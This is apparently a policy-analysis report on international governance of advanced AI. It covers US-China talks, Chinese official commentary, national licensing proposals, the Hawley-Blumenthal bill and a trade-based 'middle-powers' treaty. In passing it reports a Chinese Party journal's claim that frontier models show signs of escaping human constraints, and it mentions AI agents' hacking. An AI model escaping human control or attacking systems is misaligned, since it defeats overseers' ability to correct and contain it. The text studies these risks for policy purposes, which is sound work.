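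By the end of that week the United States and China had agreed to talk regularly about AI and to set up a channel for handling incidents. The dates don't support crediting the pressure at the UN for this. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already been working on the channel with Chinese officials the previous weekend, before the 22 countries acted. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also describes a first AI dialogue going on while Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Trump seems to object more to international bodies than to a bargain with Beijing. If so, the prospects are worse for a plan that works through many small states and slightly better for one that starts with the two largest.

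### "Joint guardrails"

The name of the new talks, the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading. Berkowitz explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, which the two sides agreed to use. They had not agreed to discuss a ban on systems far beyond human ability. It was also unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel or what each government would tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, from CBS News, reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts there thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

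Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump said the two of them "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). China's account of the meeting was short and added little. The only specific point came from Bessent, who said the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is broader than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. By late November, neither government had explained how the new commitment would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

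The United States and China negotiated each step together, so neither acted first, and neither has accepted a limit on the AI it may train. The United States also tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Those restrictions make it harder for Chinese officials to see American interest in guardrails as a sign of restraint.

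| Date in 2026 | Step | What is known about its cause |
|---|---|---|
| By August | More than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers back ControlAI's campaign | The same group briefed lawmakers in both countries |
| September | Sanders and Casar introduce their bill | No known link to a foreign measure |
| 19–20 September | American and Chinese officials discuss an incident channel | Began before the UN declaration; American officials' interest in talks seems to date from Anthropic's Mythos model |
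| 21 September | 22 countries declare that AI must stay under human control | A joint act, two months after the Hugging Face hack |
| 25–26 September | The United States and China announce the dialogue and the channel | Negotiated together |
| 16 November | The Chinese Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* warns of a threat to human survival | Presented as following from a speech by Xi; no known link to a foreign law |
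| 19–20 November | Trump and Xi discuss guardrails | Negotiated together; neither had stopped first |

There is no documented evidence that another state's unilateral restraint caused any of these steps. Accidents and new AI capabilities at American companies are more plausible causes. Chinese commentary and accounts of the UN panel's warning both mention the Hugging Face hack, which alarmed people in several countries without any government having to give anything up.

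### Do Chinese officials share the plans' view of the danger?

The *Qiushi* article is the strongest evidence that other states follow a country that acts first. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. According to the article, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect during an "intelligence explosion" and could even threaten human survival, and no single country can manage such risks. The Party generally treats *Qiushi* articles as political guidance, according to Table.Media's *National security* (2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet, as jacquesthibs reports.

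Similar pieces had also appeared before the article. In January the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published Peng and Zeng's *Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence* (2026), a conversation with the AI researcher Zeng Yi. In July Zeng told a forum in Beijing that AI had always carried a risk of replacing humans and causing their extinction. The news site Guancha published his remarks as *The Risk of AI Replacing Humans and Causing Human Extinction Has Always Existed* (2026). Zeng is an academic and doesn't speak for the government, but state media had covered his subject prominently. Later that month, after the Hugging Face hack, *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong Yan's commentary *Who Should Take the Blame for AI Possibly Getting Out of Control?* (2026), which cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that humans lose control completely and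 reported growing agreement that the risk is real. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) noted that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that Anthropic's researchers described.

On this reading, a Chinese leader might already be in a trust dilemma and would welcome proof that the United States was willing to stop. The September statement could then be a refusal to let American executives set the terms.

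The opposite reading has at least as much support. The *Qiushi* warning is a single sentence that follows others about faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. It does not call for a slowdown. Jacquesthibs adds that some people take the article as the journal's own view, not a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

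Officials with more direct power have stressed other dangers. In September, about a day before the government's dismissal of the American fears made the news, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an essay on six risks from AI. One was a threat to the security of China's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). He was concerned that hostile uses of AI could undermine China's institutions and ideology, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). In April he had written in *Qiushi* about AI mainly as a weapon and an object of rivalry between great powers, according to a summary by Trivium China (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), concludes that Beijing worries more immediately about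 people using AI to tear society apart than about AI acting on its own.

Party publications have also argued against the kind of fear that a halt requires. In *The Stronger AI Becomes, the More We Need What?*, published in June, Yang Jianlei (2026) described AI as a tool of production with no consciousness or values of its own, and warned that panic about machines replacing humans could lead to strategic misjudgement. Zhong accepts that AI may get out of control but says that China must by no means refuse to develop it. In his July speech, Xi compared AI to a fast horse that should run both quickly and steadily. *Qiushi*'s commentary *Let AI, This Swift Horse, Run Both Fast and Steady* (2026) added that stability without speed is stagnation.

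Much of the disagreement between these readings comes from different meanings of "the danger". Chinese officials and Party writers increasingly accept that people could lose control of advanced AI. ControlAI and MIRI need them to accept the stronger claim that nobody can build superintelligence safely with present methods, so nobody should try. Xi's horse metaphor assumes that AI can be controlled, as a rider controls a horse. A government that thinks good regulation will keep AI under control has reason to regulate it and continue development, which is what the Chinese publications recommend. Chinese companies seem to hold a similar view. Jacquesthibs reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", a goal it would be unlikely to advertise if China's leaders shared ControlAI's view.

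Even an American ban might not change this belief, because several Chinese writers already have an explanation for why AI is dangerous in the United States. Zhong blames the Hugging Face hack on a market-led American approach with too little attention to safety. In *The People to Fear Most Are Those Holding "Deadly Weapons"*, a September commentary in Beijing Youth Daily, Yu Yongjie (2026) argues that American companies control their government and that a strong state acting for the people can make technology a benefit. Someone who believes this would welcome an American ban as a sign that Washington had finally restrained its companies, as Beijing already can, but would not see it as a reason for China to stop.

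A second difficulty is that Chinese officials could see an American ban as another attempt to hold China back if it came with tighter chip controls, as Miotti's 2026 version might. The *Qiushi* article accuses "individual countries" of imposing unilateral export controls, forming exclusive clubs outside the UN and destroying the trust that cooperation on AI risk would need. To inform or reassure Chinese officials, the United States would have to restrict itself at least as visibly as it restricted China.

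## Can national rules show others that a halt is workable?

A national rule can serve as a demonstration even to states that distrust the motives behind it, which is how a demonstration differs from an example. Once the rule has been running for a while, outsiders can see what it costs, how well officials enforce it and which benefits of AI the country has missed. Even if Congress required licenses for AI training just to please voters, Chinese officials could learn as much from the enforcement record.

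In the RAND race model, this information matters when the cost of danger is high. With that cost set at c = 4, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If it also expects holding back to cost its economy k points, whatever its rival does, the threshold rises to (2 + k)/4, which is 75 per cent if k is 1. If k is 2 or more, even certainty that its rival will hold back is not enough. A national regime that showed the economic cost to be small would therefore make an agreement easier to reach. With a low cost of danger (c = 1), it would change nothing, because racing gives a higher payoff even if holding back has no economic cost.

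Demonstration can also backfire. If companies evaded the rules or visibly moved their investment abroad, other governments would have a documented reason to refuse.

### What each measure could show

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning national AI safety institutes into regulators that issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Data centres and cloud companies would need another to run more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, and would have to track their hardware and identify their customers. Companies building applications on a licensed model would need a third, which they would get automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable.

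| Measure | What it could show other governments | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training licences | Officials can tell permitted training from forbidden training | Whether they can recognise forbidden capabilities |
| Compute licences and a chip register | Officials can find large clusters and learn who uses them | Whether they would find a cluster that its owner hid |
| Continued use of existing and narrow AI | An economy can do well without more powerful models | The cost after many years, or when every country stops |

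Regulators could enforce a limit on computing power fairly easily, because they can calculate how much a training run uses. Capabilities are much harder to judge. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a blueprint for federal AI rules and found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. A country that introduced licensing today could show that a limit on computing power works, but it probably could not show that a ban on AIs improving other AIs works.

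The compute licence, which would apply to clusters of roughly a hundred H100 chips or more, would make the training licence harder to evade. A cluster just below that size would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could not quickly train a forbidden model on unregistered hardware unless it linked several clusters. The same cluster would reach MIRI's lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under four months.

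A register of chips mostly shows that honest owners register. To show that officials can also find owners who don't, a government could have one team hide a cluster and another search for it, then publish the results, including the failures.

The economic effect would be the hardest to demonstrate. A country that stopped training new models but let its companies rent foreign ones would still benefit from progress elsewhere, so its experience would understate the economic cost of a worldwide halt. If it banned the foreign models as well, its companies would fall behind competitors abroad, which would not happen if every country stopped. In the early years, there would also be little evidence of the benefits that AI might have brought a decade later.

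For now, governments have only forecasts of what a halt would cost, and some of those are alarming. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November 2026 midterm elections, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) connects the fall to the prospect of a Democratic Congress. A fall in share prices is a poor measure of what regulation would cost a whole economy, but a president considering a halt would notice it.

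### The American bill closest to a demonstration

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. On request, they would have to hand over code, training data and the model itself. Developers who refused could not release the system and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

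MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post giving one staff member's views, argues that the Act would lay a domestic foundation for wider governance. Its evaluation programme would be a "proof-of-concept" for compulsory evaluation and would give officials the technical skill to assess AI. It would also set a precedent for imposing costs on developers and make the United States more credible in international negotiations.

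The foundation would be useful, but the programme would be a weak demonstration of a halt. A company would comply by taking part and supplying what officials asked for, so it could legally release a model that had done badly in every test. Other governments would learn that testing is affordable, but not what happens when a regulator blocks a release. They might not learn much about the testing either, because the bill calls for it to be classified.

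The threshold would also become less useful over time. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 5 × 10²² when the programme expired after seven years. The department could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by resolution.

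The MIRI post identifies two other gaps. The bill has no international element, so the post suggests that the department should also work out how the United States could be sure that nobody was building superintelligence abroad. The bill also doesn't require disclosure before a company trains a model or uses it internally. It may give officials some access at that stage, since it counts anyone who takes steps to start a large training run as a developer, but officials would have to know about the run to ask.

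The part most relevant to a halt is a plan that the department would have to submit to Congress within 360 days. The plan would need to recommend licensing requirements and outline ways to monitor AI hardware continuously. The programme would also develop options for preventing superintelligence, including nationalisation. Congress would then have to pass another law to put any of this into effect.

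### Still in committee

The bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since 29 September 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, lists the referral as its latest action. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a member of the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said her influence might be enough to get the bill considered, but that opposition from the AI industry could still stop it.

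The alarm about AI in September 2026 gave the sponsors another chance, and they pressed congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that recent hacking by AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports no timetable for a vote on this bill or the other leading AI bills. Kennedy, a Republican senator, said an AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

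AI bills were still in committee in December, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Any that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse, so Hawley and Blumenthal would have to reintroduce theirs.

The next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, may prefer a different version. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has published her own framework, which includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). Senate negotiators have also discussed making companies responsible for designing safe products (Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026)). A House committee has already approved a narrower bill that would put the existing federal AI standards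 office into law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Some kind of federal testing law therefore looks more likely than it did in September, but Trump could veto it.

### What a country cannot show by itself

Even an excellent national regime could not show that a foreign rival can be inspected. American regulators can go to court, demand company records and protect employees who report violations, but none of those powers would help them inside a Chinese data centre. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he would be open to a universal pause if it were verifiable and "truly global", including China, but thinks this unlikely. American licensing would do little to meet those conditions.

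A national regime also could not show that anyone would catch a secret state project. The regulator works for the same government that would be hiding the project, and it may have no authority over the armed forces or intelligence agencies. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill applies to systems meant for interstate or foreign commerce, so it would not cover a classified weapons project. A foreign government would learn almost nothing from a regulator's report that it had found no secret projects.

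Rivals must both take part to show that inspection works between them. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out methods for checking a limit on the size of tests. The treaty setting that limit was signed in 1974 but took effect only in 1990, with new verification rules. The United States and China could try something similar at a few data centres before either accepted a cap on training. They would learn whether inspectors could check declared sites, but not whether inspectors could find hidden ones.

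### Where enforcement could fail in China

A demonstration is most useful to governments that could run the same system. One entrant in Apart Research's hackathon examined *A Narrow Path* in light of China's political economy and found four places where enforcement could break down. Beijing would learn little about the first two from American experience, because they come from how China is governed.

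**Regulators could give in to pressure.** Chinese regulators lack the independence that ControlAI's plan relies on, and face pressure from central government, local government and companies. The entrant imagines them tolerating an under-reported training run, then a rigged test, until a company is close to superintelligence and they either don't know or are helping to hide it. Chinese agencies already enforce AI rules in uneven campaigns that follow the Party's priorities.

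One of the entrant's examples also supports a more hopeful view. In 2020 Chinese regulators blocked the finance company Ant Group's share offering at the last minute, after its founder had criticised financial regulation. The case is poor evidence of independence, but it shows that Beijing can stop a powerful company very quickly when it wants to. For a halt, the bigger difficulty would be proving to other countries that Beijing still wanted to stop its companies.

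The entrant proposes asking for competence and openness to inspection instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry is a precedent, since the IAEA inspects it alongside Chinese bodies within Party-led ministries.

**Local officials could protect local AI companies.** Officials advance their careers through growth and investment, so they might help a leading local company shape its safety assessments or delay inspections. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Central inspections could work better for AI, because large data centres are far fewer than factories and harder to move. Smaller clusters and smuggled chips would still be a problem.

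**Companies could stay under the thresholds.** The entrant describes a laboratory that trains several models below the limit, partly on black-market chips, and merges them into a much more capable system after passing an audit. Merging may be harder than this suggests, but companies can also improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions, which a limit on training doesn't count. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulation that could help with both problems by covering a whole company once its annual research spending or computing power passed a set amount, however it divided the work. Regulators would still need reliable totals, so the entrant also suggests security features in chips and saved copies of models from different points in training. Party committees inside technology companies might help too, if their members cared about safety.

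National leaders could change their minds. China has reason to comply now because it needs foreign chips, but as it learns to make its own, it will have less to lose by leaving a treaty. Better inspection would not fix this, so the entrant wants ControlAI to build in rewards and penalties from the beginning. The same argument applies to the United States, which the entrant thinks may currently be the greater obstacle to AI governance.

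### Does any state run such a regime yet?

No state's rules currently show that a halt is workable. To show this, a country with serious AI developers would have to forbid some training that those developers wanted to do, enforce the ban for several years and publish the results.

The European Union comes closest to showing others that a halt is workable. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, whose full title ends with "If We're Lucky", reports that after the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, OpenAI informed both the public and the EU's AI Office. A European regulator received information about an accident inside an American laboratory, which is some evidence that disclosure rules can work across borders. It is less clear that the law caused OpenAI to share it. The EU also hopes to influence standards elsewhere, as LawAI notes, but its law does not cap the size of training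 runs.

China has many AI rules, but the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, questions whether they have made the country's AI safer. It asks why a country so fixated on AI regulation lags behind the United States in protecting its models against misuse. A foreign government would need evidence that China's rules work before it treated them as an example to follow.

National AI safety institutes have spread more successfully. Germany's new AI institute draws on the British one, according to LawAI. Singer sees the creation of a Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as evidence that foreign ideas about AI safety can spread to a very different political system without a treaty. But a government can set up such an institute without stopping any company from training a model, so their spread is weak evidence about whether other states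 would copy a ban.

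## Can a coalition's trade terms make joining worthwhile?

A government that is unmoved by another country's ban might still join a treaty if the trade terms made membership worthwhile. The most detailed plan for this is the middle-powers agreement, which the AI safety organisations ControlAI and Conjecture proposed in 2025. They designed it to start without the United States or China and to bring both in later.

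### How the middle-powers agreement would work

Members would first accept limits and inspections, such as the training caps and chip tracking in MIRI's draft. The agreement then adds trade restrictions and penalties to push other states to accept the same limits.

The trade restrictions would apply to every non-member, including those with no dangerous projects. Members would stop selling them AI hardware and software, and would restrict imports of their AI services. The treaty would also list red lines in AI research and set a penalty for crossing each, ranging from tighter export controls, through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes, to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

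All members would impose each penalty at the same time. If Canada alone restricted American AI services, Washington could put tariffs on Canadian cars, and Canada would probably give way. If thirty countries acted together, Washington would have to spread its retaliation among them. With a published schedule, outsiders would also know in advance which step would bring which penalty.

These measures take effect only once the members hold at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, a government can sign to show it is willing, without provoking a superpower or paying for measures too weak to work. ControlAI and Conjecture think 20 per cent is enough to put real pressure on a superpower and can be reached without a superpower's help.

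Proponents expect the coalition to grow faster as it gets bigger, because each new member adds to the market that members share and outsiders lose access to. Eventually, either superpower could seriously harm its rival by joining, since the rival would then face nearly the whole world economy alone. Neither would want to be the one left outside, so both might prefer to stop racing to build superintelligence.

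ControlAI and Conjecture concede that whether trade terms can make joining worthwhile depends on timing. A superpower that thinks superintelligence is close may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and then even complete economic isolation might not be enough to make it join.

### What 20 per cent requires

A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) describes a possible middle-power alliance of the EU, India, Japan, Canada, Brazil, Australia and the UK. The table shows whether that group, and some variations on it, would meet the two conditions. The shares are rounded estimates for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates.

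| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Does the treaty take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 34% | 29% | Yes |
| All except India | 30% | 11% | No |
| All except India, plus Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria | 32% | 21% | Yes, barely |
| All except the EU | 16% | 24% | No |
| The EU and India only | 22% | 23% | Yes |

A group of mostly rich countries easily meets the GDP condition, but to meet the population condition it needs India or at least three other very populous countries. For a group without the EU, GDP is the obstacle. India and the EU are therefore close to indispensable, and together they could activate the treaty without any other members. Measuring GDP by purchasing power would raise India's share and lower the EU's, but it wouldn't change the result in any row.

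India has stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because the treaty divides countries into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. A ban on superintelligence that applied to every country would avoid that objection. India would still have to limit its AI companies and admit inspectors, and it would risk its relations with Washington.

The EU sets trade policy as a bloc, but its sanctions need the consent of all 27 governments, so any one of them could delay a penalty that all treaty members were supposed to impose at once. The treaty could deal with this by requiring each state to pass the sanctions into law before joining.

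The two conditions also measure size rather than influence over AI. A coalition of the EU and India would include ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. A threshold based on AI computing power would measure influence better. But most of that computing power is in the United States and China, so one of them would probably have to join before the treaty took effect, a requirement the middle powers want to avoid.

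### When does a state join?

Looking only at trade terms, a state should join when

*access gained + penalties avoided > value of staying out.*

The larger a coalition's share of the world economy, the more a state gains from access to it and the more it loses from exclusion. The value of staying out includes freedom from inspections and limits, any favours a superpower offers for refusing, and whatever the state hopes to gain from superintelligence.

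Suppose that joining is worth 10 points to a state if every other state has joined, with 4 points for access and 6 for avoiding penalties. Joining a smaller coalition is worth less, in proportion to its share of the world economy, so joining one with 22 per cent is worth 2.2 points. The next table uses realistic GDP shares but invented values for staying out. In this example, the EU and India start the coalition because they fear superintelligence.

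| Who decides next (share of world GDP) | Share already inside | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, UK, Canada, Brazil, Australia (12%) | 22% | 2.2 | 2 | Join |
| Most other states (23%) | 34% | 3.4 | 3 | Join |
| China (17%) | 57% | 5.7 | 5 | Join |
| United States (26%) | 74% | 7.4 | 7 | Join |

In this example, the founders need 20 per cent of the world economy for others to join. If they had only 19 per cent, joining would be worth 1.9 points to Japan's group, which would stay out, and nobody else would follow. The 20 per cent figure matches the treaty's threshold only because of the numbers chosen. If Japan's group valued staying out at 2.5 points instead of 2, the coalition would need 25 per cent, and the EU and India would not get past 22 per cent.

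If the coalition stopped growing before the tipping point at which joining becomes worthwhile for other states, its members would be worse off than if the treaty had never started. They would already be limiting their own AI and losing trade while the United States and China kept racing. A higher activation threshold would protect them but delay the start. Since nobody knows where the tipping point is, ControlAI and Conjecture could reduce the danger by letting members suspend their duties if the coalition stopped growing.

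### How a large prize removes the tipping point

In the table, the United States values staying out at 7 points. Suppose that 3 of these come from avoiding limits and inspections, and the other 4 from a 10 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 40 points. Joining is worth at most 7.4 points to the United States, and only when every other state has joined. If American officials think their chance of winning is above 11 per cent, they stay out. If they value the prize at 400 points, a chance of just over 1 per cent is enough to keep them out.

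The coalition would then contain three-quarters of the world economy but not the United States, the country it most needed. China might also reconsider joining, because it would have to give up its own project while the American one continued. A superpower can use its membership against its rival only if the coalition's penalties would stop the rival's project.

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, the companion paper to the agreement, assumes that once AI does most AI research, the leading state's advantage can only grow, until that state can overpower every other. The paper calls a middle power's main alternative to joining the coalition the "Vassal's Wager", which means siding with a superpower and hoping that it respects its ally's sovereignty if it wins. Accepting the paper's assumption therefore gives a middle power a strong reason to join, but it also gives a superpower a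 strong reason to stay out, because the superpower could gain that advantage itself.

Sanctions do their damage over many years, so they are less of a deterrent to a government that expects to win the race to superintelligence soon. A government that expects to win in two years counts only two years of losses.

Fear of a catastrophe can restore the tipping point. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of winning the 40-point prize, so that staying out seems worth 11 points. If it also sees a 10 per cent chance that its project will cause a catastrophe, which it counts as a loss of 50 points, the value of staying out falls to 6 and joining is worthwhile again. Trade terms can therefore help persuade a superpower that already has doubts about racing, but they are unlikely to persuade one that has none.

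### What the Montreal Protocol shows

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best precedent for using trade to draw states into a treaty. To take effect, it needed ratification by 11 states that together used at least two-thirds of the controlled chemicals. It took effect in 1989, and from 1990 its parties had to ban imports of those chemicals from non-parties. In the early 1990s they also banned exports of the chemicals to non-parties and imports from them of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-parties that showed they were keeping to the limits could be exempted from these restrictions. Every member of the United Nations has now joined.

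South Korea is the usual example of a country that joined because of the trade measures. It exported goods that contained the chemicals and acceded in 1992, as the ban on products approached. The measures' effect on other countries is less clear. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help developing countries with the costs. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply. Because the fund was offered in the same period as the trade bans were threatened, the dates of accession aren't enough to separate their effects.

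The protocol also required much less than a halt to superintelligence would. American officials had calculated that cutting the chemicals would benefit the United States even if no other country did the same, and companies were developing substitutes. The value of staying out was small and falling, and no country hoped to gain world dominance from refrigerants.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which ControlAI and Conjecture cite as a precedent, offers some evidence on whether trade terms can persuade a superpower to join a treaty. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-parties. By late 1996, 65 other states had ratified it, which set the date it would take effect. American chemical companies warned the Senate that they could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997, five days before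 it took effect.

Other countries brought the Chemical Weapons Convention into force, and an American industry then lobbied for the United States to join. This is close to what the middle powers hope for. But the United States had helped negotiate the convention and was already destroying its chemical weapons. The prospect of losing trade may have won over some senators at the end, but the country didn't have to give up something it wanted.

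### What climate clubs show

The best-known calculation of how trade penalties affect coalition membership is in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015). Each member of the proposed club sets a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions, and all members put the same tariff on everything they import from non-members. Nordhaus's model divides the world into 15 regions and lets each one join or leave according to its own economic interest. He tested four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent.

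No region joined without a tariff. At the two lower carbon prices, most or all regions joined even with a very low tariff. At $50 a tonne, a 5 per cent tariff achieved nearly all the possible benefits of cooperation.

Nordhaus illustrates the mechanism with the United States' decision whether to join. He assumes a carbon price of $25 and that all other high-income countries have joined. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

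| | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, the United States does better by staying out and letting other countries cut their emissions. The tariff makes joining the better choice, and the reward for joining is larger than the penalty for staying out. Staying out would reduce American gains from trade by $15.6 billion, while joining would increase them by $36.7 billion because the United States could then put tariffs on countries still outside the coalition.

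At a carbon price of $100 a tonne, the club never attracted every region, even with a 10 per cent tariff. Cutting emissions was so costly that most regions preferred to pay the penalty, which was small because few members imposed it. At medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price was lower than it would have been if the club had required only $50. A halt could fail in the same way if its terms were too demanding, since countries that valued superintelligence highly would stay out, which would reduce the penalty for others that did the same.

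India joined in 53 per cent of the cases that included a tariff, compared with 83 per cent for the EU. The difference depends mostly on how carbon-intensive an economy is and how much it trades, so it has little bearing on AI. But it does show that a penalty big enough to bring in one essential member may be too small to bring in another.

These results come from a model, and no group of countries has tried a uniform penalty tariff for climate policy. The model also assumes that non-members don't retaliate. Nordhaus wanted to change international trade law to forbid retaliation, but many of the countries the tariffs target would have to agree to that change.

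### Why AI is a harder case

Nordhaus's tariffs are easy to keep up because a country that imposes a small tariff usually gains from it. He points out that many other sanctions also hurt the country imposing them. Restrictions on foreign AI services have this problem. The best models are American, so a middle power that shut them out would make its own companies less productive, and the loss would grow with each new model.

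*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction with no frontier developer but some influence over how companies deploy models there. Its companies and citizens have no comparable domestic product to buy, so they are valuable customers for foreign developers. This gives its government leverage, but also makes a boycott hard to sustain.

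Taxing foreign AI services instead of banning them might cost less, and members could spend the revenue on the companies that suffered most. Such a tax would be closer to Nordhaus's tariff, but it would put less pressure on the United States.

AI services are harder to stop at a border than goods such as refrigerators because they cross as data. Governments could block the large commercial providers, which have offices, contracts and bank accounts. They would find it much harder to block openly released models, which anyone can download and run at home. The restrictions would probably reduce American AI companies' revenue without completely stopping people from using their models.

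A climate club can also do a lot of good without including every country. Iverson (2024) adds a second tier to Nordhaus's model, whose members must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's carbon price or face tariffs. Only the United States and the EU form a stable first tier, but the arrangement still achieves about a third of the ideal cut in emissions, four and a half times as much as countries would achieve without cooperating. A partial halt would be worth much less, because a single project outside it could build superintelligence.

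Tiers could still help with countries that have no advanced AI industry. These countries have little to give up and could join on easier terms, for example by registering large data centres and refusing to host projects that members had banned. Their membership would add to the coalition's population and leave companies fewer places to move.

### Certifying countries instead of punishing them

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes trade terms that look more like ordinary safety regulation. An International AI Organization would check whether each country had adequate AI rules and enforced them. Certified countries would refuse imports from uncertified countries if any part of the supply chain had involved AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries.

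The idea comes from aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country supervises its airlines. If a country falls short of the standards, American regulators can bar its airlines from flying to the United States. China recognises foreign flight crew licences only if they meet the same standards. Each government decides whom to let in, so no world authority has to punish anyone.

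The proposal also addresses countries that would rather leave enforcement to others. After some lead time, a country could keep its certificate only if its own laws blocked trade with uncertified countries. A government that wanted to exempt a friendly but uncertified country would then risk losing its own access to every certified market. Trager and colleagues point out that countries would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules, whereas normally enforcement is what requires coordination.

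This could help the middle-powers agreement, whose members will be tempted to let others impose the penalties. But it works only after most large markets have joined. If the certified group is small, a country might prefer to lose its certificate and keep trading with the United States.

Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that trade makes treaties work. The study found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. But the successful treaties in that study were mainly about trade and finance, so they are weaker evidence that trade penalties can make countries obey a treaty about something else.

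Certification would also be of limited use for a halt because it covers only civilian AI, so a country could hold a certificate while its army worked on superintelligence. Supply chains have also become harder to police since 2023, because AI now writes so much software that almost any manufactured product may depend on it. A strict rule would be close to a general embargo, but a lenient one would miss most of what Trager and colleagues wanted to cover. Certifying only AI services and data centres would be more practical, though the penalty would be smaller.

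Certification also wouldn't stop AI development unless the standards prohibited it. Trager and colleagues wanted minimum safety rules that most governments could accept. A coalition could add a ban on superintelligence to the standards, but countries that would have welcomed safety rules might then decline to apply for certification.

### Would the members stay together?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht credits ControlAI and Conjecture with honesty about what it would take for middle powers to stop superintelligence, but thinks it would be impossible to persuade governments to adopt their plan. He argues that it commits members completely and gives them no way to back out, while any that defect stand to gain a great deal. He also expects governments with tight budgets and worries about their standing to resist using their influence on a global mission.

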